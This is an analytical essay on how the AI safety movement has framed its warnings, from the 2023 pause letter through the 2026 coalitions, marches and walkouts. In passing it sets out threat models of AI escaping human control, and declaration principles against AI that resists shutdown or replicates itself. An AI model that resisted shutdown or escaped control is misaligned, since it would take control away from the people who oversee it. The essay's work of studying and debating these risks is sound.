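The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in 2023. The letter, which has 31,810 signatures, described AI labs as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build systems that even their creators could not understand or reliably control. It warned of dangers from propaganda and lost jobs to nonhuman minds that might replace humanity, and objected to leaving decisions about these risks to "unelected tech leaders".

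The institute proposed that all labs stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, in a way that others could verify. If they did not do so quickly, it wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, and outside auditors would check compliance. The institute also wanted regulators for AI, tracking of large computing resources, legal liability for harm and public money for safety research.

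To persuade readers that a pause could work, the institute pointed out that society had already held back from human cloning and other dangerous technologies. It also quoted OpenAI's view that independent review before training might be important "at some point" and replied that this point had arrived.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit that works on research, recruitment and advocacy, published a 22-word statement. It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compared the risk with pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included Hinton and Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

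The statement offers almost no diagnosis beyond the word "extinction" and blames no one. Its remedy is to make the risk a global priority, but it proposes no specific measures. This was probably necessary to get the signatures, since Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei would have had trouble signing a text that accused their companies of an out-of-control race.

The organisers had the limited aim of making AI's most severe risks easier to discuss. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quotes the statement's preamble, which said that people found it hard to voice concern about these risks and that a short text might help. The announcement in *Statement on AI Extinction Signed by AGI Labs, Top Academics* expressed the hope of moving the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that people can discuss in public without seeming extreme. Dan Hendrycks,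 the center's director, came closer to proposing a remedy in the press release, asking for the same level of international effort that had gone into reducing the risk of nuclear war.

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, restated the whole frame for general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they think that loss of control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI. The publisher's description blames a race between companies and countries. But the title applies to any builder, so the deeper cause is the technology itself. The machines in the book have strange preferences of their own and no hatred of people, but people are made of atoms that the machines could use for something else.

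On this diagnosis, a halt in one country or company is not enough, because any builder would bring disaster. A review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in India's World describes the proposed remedy as a worldwide halt under an international treaty, with inspectors monitoring clusters of AI chips as they now monitor nuclear facilities. The reviewer expects many readers to dismiss this as impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that it sounds extreme, but reply that humanity has done difficult things before when survival was clearly at stake.

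A review in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, objects that the diagnosis depends on three open questions: how hard it is to make an AI's goals match human ones, whether a hostile AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. The third matters a great deal for the remedy, because if early systems cause visible but limited disasters, governments may learn from them in time, and a treaty would be only one of several possible responses.

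The Future of Life Institute also released the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that the work could be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. According to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), they included the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist. The statement has since gathered 134,015 signatures.

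Hardin's press release supplies the diagnosis and the culprit that the statement itself lacks. It accuses technology companies of pursuing dangerous systems without safeguards or public consent, and its list of dangers runs from economic displacement to extinction. The appeal to motives had also shifted from safety to fairness. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, complained that nobody building these systems had asked humanity whether it agreed.

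| Text | Who or what is to blame | Remedy | Main audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | AI labs in a race, and the people who lead them | A pause of at least six months, by government order if necessary, and audited safety rules | AI labs, then governments |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Nobody named | A "global priority", with no measure attached | Officials, experts and journalists |
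| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, September 2025 | A race between companies and countries, and a technology that nobody can control | An immediate worldwide halt under a treaty, with monitored chip clusters | General readers and political leaders |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Nobody in the statement; technology companies in the press release | A prohibition until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it | The general public, across parties and faiths |

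The remedy became stricter but narrower. The 2023 pause was to be temporary but covered every system beyond the best one on the market. The 2025 prohibition has no end date but applies only to superintelligence, so a company could sign it and keep selling better products for years. It also doesn't specify who would enforce it or decide that scientists had reached a consensus. This helps explain why people with little else in common could sign. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described it as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense". Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in the same press release that experts wanted to ban superintelligence.

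Short, vague texts are good for collecting signatures, but Cress and Snow's research on homelessness suggests that they do little to win specific changes. The pause letter, which called for regulators, auditors and liability rules, gave sympathetic officials many more concrete proposals to act on.

### Present harms and future risks

In *Contesting the Rise of Artificial Intelligence*, Taleghani and Faik (2024) analysed the websites of 39 movement organisations concerned with AI. They sorted the frames into four kinds, according to whether a frame mainly described a problem or a solution and whether it dealt with present or future effects of AI.

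| | Present effects | Future effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mainly the problem | Harms | Risks |
| Mainly the solution | Remedial | Preventative |

They argue that frames with different tasks complement each other. For example, Robert Williams, a Black man in Detroit, was wrongfully arrested after a facial recognition system misidentified him, and according to Waging Nonviolence (2025), activists rallied around his case. A group that publicises such an arrest gives another group a reason to draft rules on facial recognition, and those rules give the first group a remedy to propose. Similarly, a forecast that humans will lose control of AI gives people a reason to discuss inspecting chip clusters, and a workable inspection plan makes the forecast easier to face.

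Taleghani and Faik, by contrast, found tension between frames about the present and frames about the future. One likely reason is that someone like Williams can testify about a present harm, while the case for a future risk rests on forecasts, experiments and argument. People who trust one kind of evidence often distrust the other. The remedies also compete for the attention of the same legislators and regulators, and for the same grants. Critics fear that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, and researchers have tested this claim in experiments.

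The two concerns are compatible. The pause letter included questions about propaganda and the replacement of humanity in the same paragraph, and the Center for AI Safety wrote in its press release that addressing existing harms was crucial. But an organisation has limited money and can get only so many meetings with officials, so it must set priorities.

Websites show how organisations present themselves but are a poor guide to what visitors conclude from them. The study also came out before the 2025 book and statement, and the effort to combine the two time frames has advanced since.

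### The dispute over the word "safety"

The argument about present and future is also about what "AI safety" covers. *What Is AI Safety?*, by the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), distinguishes three answers. On the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and use of AI systems. On the Catastrophic Conception, the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from future systems. On the Engineering Conception, AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, and work belongs to the field if it uses that discipline's methods for finding hazards in designed systems, estimating their likelihood and reducing them.

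A study of whether hiring software discriminates against women counts as AI safety under the first account, is marginal or excluded under the second, and counts under the third only if it uses engineering methods. A philosopher's essay on whether a superintelligent machine would seek power counts under the first two accounts but not the third.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini observe that many people in the field say they hold the first view but act as if they held the second. Wikipedia's article on AI safety, for instance, defines the field as preventing harmful consequences in general, then describes it as particularly concerned with existential risk. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the first view because it explains why such different work, from philosophy to the detection of abnormal inputs, belongs together. They also argue that it should reduce harm, because it would give researchers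 on bias, privacy and misinformation a place in the funding decisions and political discussions now held under the heading of AI safety.

Defenders of a broad definition of AI safety answer the objection that it excludes nothing by noting that it leaves out work on whether companies have a legitimate right to the power that AI gives them, and work on how AI might help people flourish. The practical case for a broad definition is weaker, because nobody has shown that a broader field would reduce more harm, and a narrower one might concentrate scarce talent on dangers that others neglect.

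Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, study how the word has changed rather than recommend a definition. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to broaden in meaning. "Bullying" once meant repeated, intentional aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. It later came to include milder acts, which Haslam calls vertical creep, and new settings such as workplaces and the internet, which he calls horizontal creep.

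They start from safety science, which defines a safe system as one without unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment. They find that AI safety has expanded horizontally to include existential risk and systemic injustice, such as biased lending. It has also expanded vertically to include effects on mood and emotional wellbeing, such as dependence on a chatbot.

By this measure, extinction is as new to "safety" as discrimination is. This is surprising, because extinction seems to be the ordinary safety concern about death on the largest scale. Fearnley and Habli reply that existential risk also covers the loss of human agency and of the capacity to create value. Their baseline is harder to defend as history, since Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase "AI safety". Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces that meaning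 to early cybernetics and to a 1960 essay in which the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that machines might dominate people. On this account, two traditions used the same word, and the movement's own usage widened from extinction towards everyday harms.

Fearnley and Habli see benefits in the broader meaning of safety, because engineers who assess an AI system now look at a wider range of effects and developers have to state which harms they have considered. But the expansion has also caused quarrels within the field and made the term less meaningful. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that the governments' declaration had stretched safety to include "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared it to asking a workplace safety inspectorate to prevent discrimination and find new jobs for laid-off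 staff. The term's vagueness also helps companies present ordinary improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

Wang sees the vagueness more favourably. He calls AI safety a boundary object, something that different communities can share without agreeing on its exact meaning. In the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, safety included protection from discrimination. In SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, it mainly meant preventing mass casualties or very large financial losses. A model could meet either standard and fail the other. The shared word lets both groups join the same discussion, but it can also hide that they want different laws.

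### What audiences make of these frames

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people make sense of AI. They used 371,312 newspaper articles, about 1.39 million posts from verified Twitter accounts, and 57 interviews with 44 AI professionals, 13 of whom they interviewed in both 2021 and 2023. They used software to group the words in the articles and posts into topics. On Twitter, the words closest to the topic of existential risk included "utopia" and "singularity" as well as "destroy" and "wipe out", which reflects the mixture of hope and alarm among the movement's founders.

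Three debates came up in the interviews: whether AI works by expert design or learns its abilities from data, whether it is a tool or something like a colleague, and whether to slow its development or speed it up. In the last debate, people tended to stress either the benefits or the risks and seldom weighed them together. One participant, called Sergio in the study, said that he switches off completely when he hears a word like "catastrophic".

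Anthis and colleagues asked the professionals who was responsible for AI's effects on society, the question on which diagnosis depends, and they found it hard to answer. Some pointed to developers and others to people who misuse the technology, but the most common answer was the data. In the pause letter, by contrast, the culprits were the labs. Many of the professionals worked in the industry, so they had some reason to prefer an answer that blamed nobody.

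The study also suggests how a warning can backfire. An advocate says that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate AI strictly. As the message spreads, the call for regulation drops out, and investors hear only that superintelligence is coming. Such warnings helped to inspire the founding of OpenAI, for example. Anthis and colleagues consider this mechanism plausible but did not test it. They interviewed English-speaking professionals recruited through LinkedIn and finished in mid-2023, so the study cannot show how ordinary people received the 2025 texts.

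Transformer reports that in a 2025 survey of the public by the Seismic Foundation, which works on public engagement with AI, every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its concerns about AI. Women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, although few women work in the technical part of the field.

The foundation also took part in a message test with 1,063 respondents, described in the Centre for Future Generations' *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization*. The researchers tested messages about different dangers and singled out risks to jobs and children as the more promising themes. They suggest that talk of extinction gets little response because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth (which AI's abilities may follow), and can't connect the story with their own lives. Benford and Snow's theory would predict this last problem.

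The Seismic Foundation worked on both the survey and the message test, so neither independently confirms the other. Both also came before the break-ins of 2026, which may have made loss of control seem less remote. The researchers are right that communication about existential risk has not produced sustained mobilisation, but for most of its history the movement spoke to experts and officials and made little effort to mobilise anyone else.

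People can rank AI low among their worries and still believe that it threatens humanity, because a ranking forces them to choose and they may worry more about having a job next year. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 press release cited a poll in which 61% of Americans thought AI threatened humanity's future. In the poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement, 64% of Americans said that superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agreed that it was safe and controllable, and 73% wanted robust regulation.

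The wording of that poll helped its sponsor. Only 5% supported the status quo, but the poll described it as "fast, unregulated development", according to a summary beneath the forum post *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025). Few people would endorse that for any technology. Tegmark claimed from this result that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". But that 95% would include people with no opinion, and people who reject unregulated development could still want a well-regulated race. The 64% figure is sounder because it comes from a question about superintelligence itself, though "until it is safe" is also an easy condition to accept.

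General hostility to AI is also distinct from agreement with the AI safety movement. In an NBC News poll that Transformer cites, American voters viewed AI less favourably on balance than ICE, the highly disputed immigration enforcement agency. A voter who dislikes AI because of a data centre near a school has a grievance against the same companies as the movement does, but may not care about its diagnosis.

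### Agreement without action

The movement has done much better at winning agreement than at getting people to act. Signing a statement is free and takes a minute. In March 2026, a protest called Stop the AI Race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people to Anthropic's office in San Francisco, according to Transformer. It is unfair to compare one demonstration in one city with a worldwide petition, but San Francisco is where the movement has some of its strongest support. The protest's demand was also hard to rally behind, since it asked company heads to commit to a pause if everyone else did.

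Waging Nonviolence found the same pattern in the wider opposition to AI in 2025. Protests had some successes, including a campaign that led Google to withdraw from a program, but these were scattered, local and limited to particular harms. They had not united into a broader movement as climate protests did.

Judged by Benford's four motives, AI safety seems weakest at giving ordinary people a reason to believe their effort would matter. It appeals heavily to severity and urgency, and the two 2025 texts also appeal to fairness and public consent. But readers who approve of a treaty between governments can do little to bring one about. John Sherman, a former television producer who now runs a nonprofit on AI risk, told Transformer that the task was less to persuade people that superintelligence is bad than to persuade them "that they can make a difference".

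Severe and urgent warnings may also move a few people to violence. In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written online about existential risk. Transformer argued that such an attack may have been foreseeable once a technical community had sounded the alarm before building a broad movement to channel people's fear. PauseAI, whose online forum the man had used, condemned the attack without reservation. One case is weak evidence about the effect of a message that has reached millions, and Transformer notes that decades of climate warnings have not led to the violence one might expect.

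The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing Social Implications of AI Toolkit* (2026) advises communicators to reduce fatalism by beginning with a plain explanation of how AI works, keeping the people who design and deploy it in view, and presenting problems as solvable through public action. AI safety groups could follow this advice without changing their beliefs. The toolkit also recommends clearly distinguishing AI from human thinking, because the distinction reduces fear and makes room for accountability. That is harder for a movement whose central warning is that machines may pursue their own goals and outthink the people who made them.

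## How the message is joined to other causes

Teachers' unions, churches, parents' groups and opponents of data centres have active members, which AI safety lacks. For about a decade the movement's donors concentrated on elite institutions, spending hundreds of millions of dollars, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). More recently, safety groups have tried to reach a wider public. ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on powerful AI, sponsored an episode of the YouTube science programme SciShow that got 1.8 million views. A sponsored video can make people aware of a danger, but an ally with its own members can also bring them to a meeting or a lawmaker's office.

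### Four kinds of frame alignment

In 1986, David Snow and his colleagues described four kinds of "frame alignment", their term for linking a movement's view of the world to that of its possible recruits.

Frame bridging joins groups whose frames are compatible but who were not connected. This mostly means making contact, and in the 1980s organisations did much of it by post and telephone. The new ally keeps its beliefs and only has to accept the partnership. The American Federation of Teachers came to AI safety this way. Its president, Randi Weingarten, talked for months with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and found his organisation's outlook close to her union's guidelines for AI in schools. She says in Nguyen's *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), a report for The Verge, that the two groups had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while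 without knowing it". Bridging fails when the groups agree on less than they thought, which they may not discover until they have to act together.

Amplification takes a value or belief that people already hold and makes it feel urgent. Snow and his colleagues described residents of Austin, Texas, who opposed a Salvation Army shelter in their neighbourhood by appealing to family and the safety of their homes. The Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, works similarly. Hardin (2026), in *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, puts its budget at up to $8 million and lists Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first states. Viewers only have to accept that AI threatens something they care about. But that value may lead them to a remedy the movement didn't have in mind. A mother alarmed by her son's chatbot, for example, may want an age limit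 and consider the problem solved once she has it.

Extension changes the movement more than it changes the ally. The movement adds causes that were incidental to its aims but matter to the people it wants as allies, and they accept its original aim as one item on a shared list. In March 2026, for example, the Future of Life Institute moved well beyond its original concern with large-scale risks when Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with it on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from AI companion apps. Benford and Snow found that extension often starts quarrels within a movement over purity, efficiency and turf. The newer causes may also use up time and money that the original one needs.

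Transformation asks people to replace their understanding of a subject with a new one. Campaigners against drunk driving, for example, taught the public to see a fatal crash as a crime rather than bad luck. Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future* describes a student at the University of Leicester, Laiba Rehman, who began studying biology alongside astrophysics because she hoped to cure death. As she learned more about AI, she came to believe that it could cause human extinction within two years, and she says she cries about it a few times a week. She put her degree on hold and now volunteers with PauseAI. Transformation gives a movement its most committed members, but very few of them, because most people will not rearrange their lives around a forecast.

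Coalitions of organisations seldom attempt frame transformation, because the head of a union cannot ask all its members to adopt new beliefs. The two main coalitions of 2026 relied on the other kinds of frame alignment, and each left out different people.

### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In early January 2026 about 90 people met in a Marriott hotel in New Orleans to talk about AI. Tegmark had invited church leaders, union representatives, conservative academics, progressive organisers and commentators from Donald Trump's MAGA movement, and none of the participants knew who else was coming until they walked in. They approved principles that the organisers had developed over several workshops, and 94% of those present supported even the least popular one. The institute published the principles on 4 March as *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026).

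The organisers deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. In 2017 the same institute had drawn up the Asilomar AI Principles, whose signatories included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis. Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, told Nguyen that corporate interests tended to take over such gatherings because of their size and money. The industry's absence must also have made agreement easier, because everyone there could blame it.

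The declaration has 33 principles under five headings.

| Heading | Principles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping humans in charge | 7 | No superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it; off-switches; no systems that replicate themselves or resist shutdown |
| Avoiding concentration of power | 6 | No AI monopolies; no bailouts for AI companies; broadly shared benefits |
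| Protecting the human experience | 7 | No exploitation of children's emotional attachment; testing of chatbots for effects such as suicidal thoughts; labels on AI-generated content |
| Human agency and liberty | 6 | No legal personhood for AI; rights over personal data |
| Responsibility and accountability for AI companies | 7 | Legal liability for developers; criminal penalties for some executives; independent safety standards |

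The demand about superintelligence is almost word for word the one in the institute's October 2025 statement, but the reason behind it is gone. Neither "extinction" nor "existential" appears in the principles or the preamble. The preamble instead criticizes a "race to replace" people, first in creative work and care and then in most jobs and decisions. It lists dangers to security, prosperity, privacy, democracy, childhood, family and faith. The closest the text comes to existential risk is a principle that AI must not "irreversibly limit our agency over our future". This restates half of the usual definition of that risk, the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, in words that a union official can sign without believing that AI might kill everyone.

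Three large labour bodies signed: the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions. Religious signatories included the Congress of Christian Leaders and, as an individual, Walter Kim, the president of the National Association of Evangelicals. Parents RISE! signed for parents, as did Megan Garcia, who had sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. AI safety signatories included the Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, PauseAI, the youth advocacy group Encode, and Evitable, which the AI researcher David Krueger runs. Several staff of the Center for AI Safety signed as individuals. Other individual endorsers ranged from Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, who was Barack Obama's national security adviser, and the consumer advocate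 Ralph Nader.

A list of signatories is weak evidence of commitment. By May this one also included a travel business and an association of audiobook narrators, and it listed several organisations twice. Project Liberty Institute, a technology policy group, signed in support of the "animating vision" but added that some provisions on liability and competition would need more work. The 33 principles are not ranked, so each signatory can campaign for the three or four it cares about and ignore the rest.

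The declaration's principles don't mention data centres, electricity, water or the climate, although local anger about AI was often about these issues. They may have been left out to keep conservatives' support, but nobody involved seems to have given a reason.

Religious leaders have also linked AI safety to their own teaching. In July 2026 the Vatican gathered scientists and other thinkers for a Rome Declaration on human control over machines. According to Religion Watch's *On/File*, Cardinal Baldassare Reina argued there that no algorithm belongs at the centre of decisions about humanity's survival. The physicist Brian Schmidt, who attended, estimated that he might reach a million people, while the Pope could reach two billion.

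### An alliance that had to share an office

Humans First, which also signed the declaration, tried to unite left and right in a single organisation. In March 2026 it gathered dozens of New Yorkers in a church hall. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, represented the MAGA side. One organiser, Jeremy Ornstein, had become known through the Sunrise Movement, a youth climate campaign.

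Exactly a month later Humans First relaunched itself as a group of "grassroots conservatives" under Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the Trump rally of 6 January 2021. Kremer called the joint version a great idea in theory. "The left and the right operate in completely different ways," she told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026), citing their vocabulary as an example. Ornstein moved to a new organisation whose partners are nearly all on the left.

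Bridging between causes fails when their supporters have to make practical decisions together. Bannon and Weingarten could endorse the same sentences because they never had to write a leaflet together, choose a candidate or share a mailing list. Humans First had to make such decisions every week.

### One narrow demand

Michaël Trazzi organises Stop the AI Race, the campaign behind the March protest at Anthropic's office. The marchers went on to OpenAI and xAI that day. Their only demand at each company was that its head publicly promise to pause work on the most advanced models if every other lab did too. Hassabis had already said he was open to such a pause, according to the event page of Stop The AI Race (2026). In February, Anthropic had dropped its own commitment to stop if its AI became too dangerous.

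The March coalition came mostly from the movement itself. Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, said the speakers included Nate Soares of MIRI, Krueger, and representatives of PauseAI, Humans First and QuitGPT, a consumer campaign against ChatGPT. He told reporters, according to Futurism, that the reason for the march was that AI that could automate AI research and improve itself might cause human extinction. The event page lists 189 people as having attended.

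Data-centre campaigns were the obvious place to find more people. Chow and Booth's *The People vs AI* describes nearly 200 Republicans and Democrats gathering in Virginia over the local effects of data centres. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that town halls on the subject had moved outdoors to fit everyone. For the next march, on 11 July, Trazzi announced 13 groups and about 200 people. He quoted the blogger Scott Alexander's estimate that around half the participants came from groups opposed to data centres.

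The demand hardly changed to accommodate them. Trazzi now included China in the condition, but he was still asking company heads to stop if everyone else did. Sloan (2026), who marched, wrote in *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* that he went because he admired the protest's precision, and that he would have stayed away from one organised around the diffuse idea that AI is bad.

The demand did change in September, because of a political opportunity rather than new partners. Dario Amodei and Altman had both just called for governments to slow AI development. Trazzi responded within days with a Thursday morning march to ask San Francisco's mayor and board of supervisors to declare an "AI Emergency" and enforce a pause within the city. About two dozen people came to the rally on 17 September, according to *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026).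 Turnout probably fell largely because the march was held at short notice on a working day. The new demand was also easier to argue against, because it dropped the earlier condition that everybody would stop together.

### The Freeze AI Now walkout

Irreplaceable, the organisation Ornstein joined, launched in August 2026 with founders who included climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions, according to KQED's *‘Freeze AI Now:’ Bay Area Activists Rally Outside OpenAI Headquarters* (2026). On its website it asks for "a say, a stake, a slowdown", meaning that people should decide how and where AI is used, the economy should work for everyone, and nobody should develop AI that poses "existential risks to humans and the planet". The words "and the planet" allow climate campaigners to read "existential" in the sense it has in their own movement.

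Irreplaceable's timetable is slow for a group that warns of a doomsday machine. *Our Plan* allots 2026 to finding supporters and 2027 to bringing workers, parents, teachers, nurses and faith leaders together with labour, consumer, child-safety and climate organisations. In 2028 the coalition would press election candidates for their views, and in 2029 it would push a new president and Congress to legislate within a hundred days. The group wants binding rules enacted by 1 January 2030. Many people in AI safety, including the field's largest funder, think transformative AI could arrive before then.

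The walkout came much sooner, on 20 October, under the slogan "Freeze AI Now". The slogan comes from the early-1980s campaign for a nuclear weapons freeze, which *Freeze AI!* (Lovely, 2026) had recommended as a model a month earlier. But the nuclear campaigners wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop together, while the walkout called for a national freeze. Stop the AI Race's conditional pause is closer to the nuclear campaign's demand.

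Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* named 18 partners in the week before the event and had 22 two days later. Climate and environmental groups were prominent among them, including the Sunrise Movement, Climate Defenders, the Campus Climate Network and Food & Water Watch. Other partners included the trade union National Nurses United, the Women's March and youth groups such as Voters of Tomorrow. The AI safety groups were Stop the AI Race, Evitable and Humans in Control. None of the partners was a church or an obviously conservative group. Only Evitable and the consumer group Public Citizen had also signed the Pro-Human declaration as organisations by May. The walkout's coalition is therefore centred on climate and stays on one side of the party divide, unlike the Pro-Human coalition, which crosses that divide and leaves out climate.

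Extinction was more prominent in the walkout's text than in the declaration, because Irreplaceable quoted its opponents to make the case. Of the seven quotations it printed, five came from current or former employees of AI companies, including Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The other two came from the senators Chris Murphy and Bernie Sanders. Below the quotations, Irreplaceable wrote that "the people building AI say it could kill us all", then described stolen work, lost jobs, climate damage and surveillance in its own words. Because an Anthropic researcher had already made the forecast of extinction, a nurses' union would not have to vouch for it.

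Fight for the Future's *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) uses the same device. The digital rights group, known for campaigns against AI in surveillance and warfare, refused to trust "self-interested billionaires" to regulate themselves but took their warnings as a reason for strict regulation. The admissions of September 2026 made bridging possible for a group like this, because it could accept that advanced AI is dangerous and still distrust the people who build it.

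The walkout spread widely but drew few people to each site. KQED reported activists in 50 cities and college campuses, including about two dozen outside OpenAI in San Francisco, where Ornstein and an organiser from Stop the AI Race both spoke. Dozens of students took part at SUNY Purchase, near New York, according to News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). If two or three dozen people came to each of 50 places, the national total was between 1,000 and 2,000. That is a guess from two sites, and a large crowd in Boston or New York would raise it. The total would still be several times the size of any Stop the AI Race march.

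| Protest in 2026 | Partners | Demand | Target | Reported size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the AI Race, 21 March | Mostly AI safety groups | Each company pauses if all the others do | Heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI | Dozens; 189 on the event page |
| Stop the AI Race, 11 July | 13 groups, with data-centre opponents about half of those taking part | The same, with China included | Heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | About 200 expected |
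| Stop the AI Race, 17 September | None named | An "AI Emergency" and a pause in the city | San Francisco's mayor and supervisors | About two dozen |
| Freeze AI Now, 20 October | 22 climate, labour, youth, women's and AI safety groups | A national freeze while the public and Congress set rules | Congress | 50 cities and campuses; about two dozen outside OpenAI |

Whether partners join before or after the demands are set seems to matter. In July, partners joined a march that already had a demand, and the demand remained. Irreplaceable, whose founders included climate and labour people, wrote a platform in which preventing existential risk is one of three planks. The walkout's main slogan was a promise not to give up "our careers, our backyards, our privacy, or our lives", with lives last.

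The message changed again when it reached the crowd. Signs outside OpenAI read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech" and "Water For People, Not Data Centers". Students at Purchase worried about entry-level coding jobs and about classmates who could no longer write an essay. In Boston, organisers expected speeches on jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, according to Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). These details suggest that extinction was not the students' first concern, but they can't show that the students had no fear of it, because reporters choose whom to quote.

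### The dispute over breadth

Alex McCoy was in charge of building the left-wing side of Humans First when Transformer interviewed him in the spring. He starts from the industry's "hard power in dollars and political influence". Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by AI executives and venture capitalists, had by then reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy believes that no argument, however good, will outweigh that much money, so AI safety has to ally with groups that can lend it power. Such groups fight hardest over problems they already feel, so he expects the protests that matter to be about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He calls these issues symptoms of a disease, which is that a few billionaires and executives answer to nobody. He also thinks that Congress will pass AI legislation in any case, and that whoever has organised will shape it.

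John Sherman makes a similar case by asking people to imagine a family in Ohio. The father dislikes the new AI rules at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the school, one child spends hours on ChatGPT, and another wants to leave college for construction work. Sherman cares most about extinction but would begin with any of these concerns, since "we have to take side roads to get to the destination". The message test that identified jobs and children as the more promising themes supports his choice of where to begin.

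In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer on AI policy, argues that movements hold together through vague ideas and specific demands, and treat a change of demand as betrayal. AI safety has to keep changing its demands because the technology changes. A movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level, or around a fixed amount of training compute, would by now be defending something unworkable. AI safety also lacks a visible measure of success, since nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths as they move from seat belts to speed limits.

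Leicht expects related popular causes to fill that gap. General dislike of technology companies, or worry about the environment, would shape what the movement asks for. Politicians could then satisfy people who want "AI regulation" with measures that do little about catastrophe. Transformer reports that he worries about an "omnicause", in which existential risk gets pushed out of whatever law finally passes. He also thinks officials would start to dismiss genuine public support as the product of paid organisers, and opponents would blame serious researchers for the worst behaviour of protesters.

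*AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that experts can lose credibility by taking up other causes. If a scientist warned on television that an asteroid will hit the Earth and posted about zoning reform between interviews, her audience would start to wonder how real the asteroid is, even if she were right about zoning. The comparison applies best to individual experts. A coalition can divide causes among its speakers, and listeners are unlikely to doubt a nurse's sincerity about hospital staffing because another speaker at the same rally talks about superintelligence.

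McCoy and Sherman disagree with Leicht mainly about what happens when a coalition gets an official's attention. They expect the allies' numbers to get existential risk onto the agenda along with the coalition's other issues. Leicht expects the official to pick whichever issue is easiest to act on.

### What the coalitions asked for and won

Leicht's fear of populist capture has mostly not come true in the wording of demands. The Pro-Human declaration calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Irreplaceable wants "a legal wall" against AI that puts humans at risk. Even after populists captured Humans First, its conservative version kept a safety demand close to the movement's core. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed its letter asking the president to examine and approve the most powerful models before release.

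The results fit his argument better. The Future of Life Institute's clearest gain from a government in the weeks around the declaration was the Florida partnership on counsellor training and harm reports, which concerns companion apps. The partnership may help families, but it does nothing about superintelligence. Its timing also proves little about the declaration's effect, because DeSantis was already interested in the subject.

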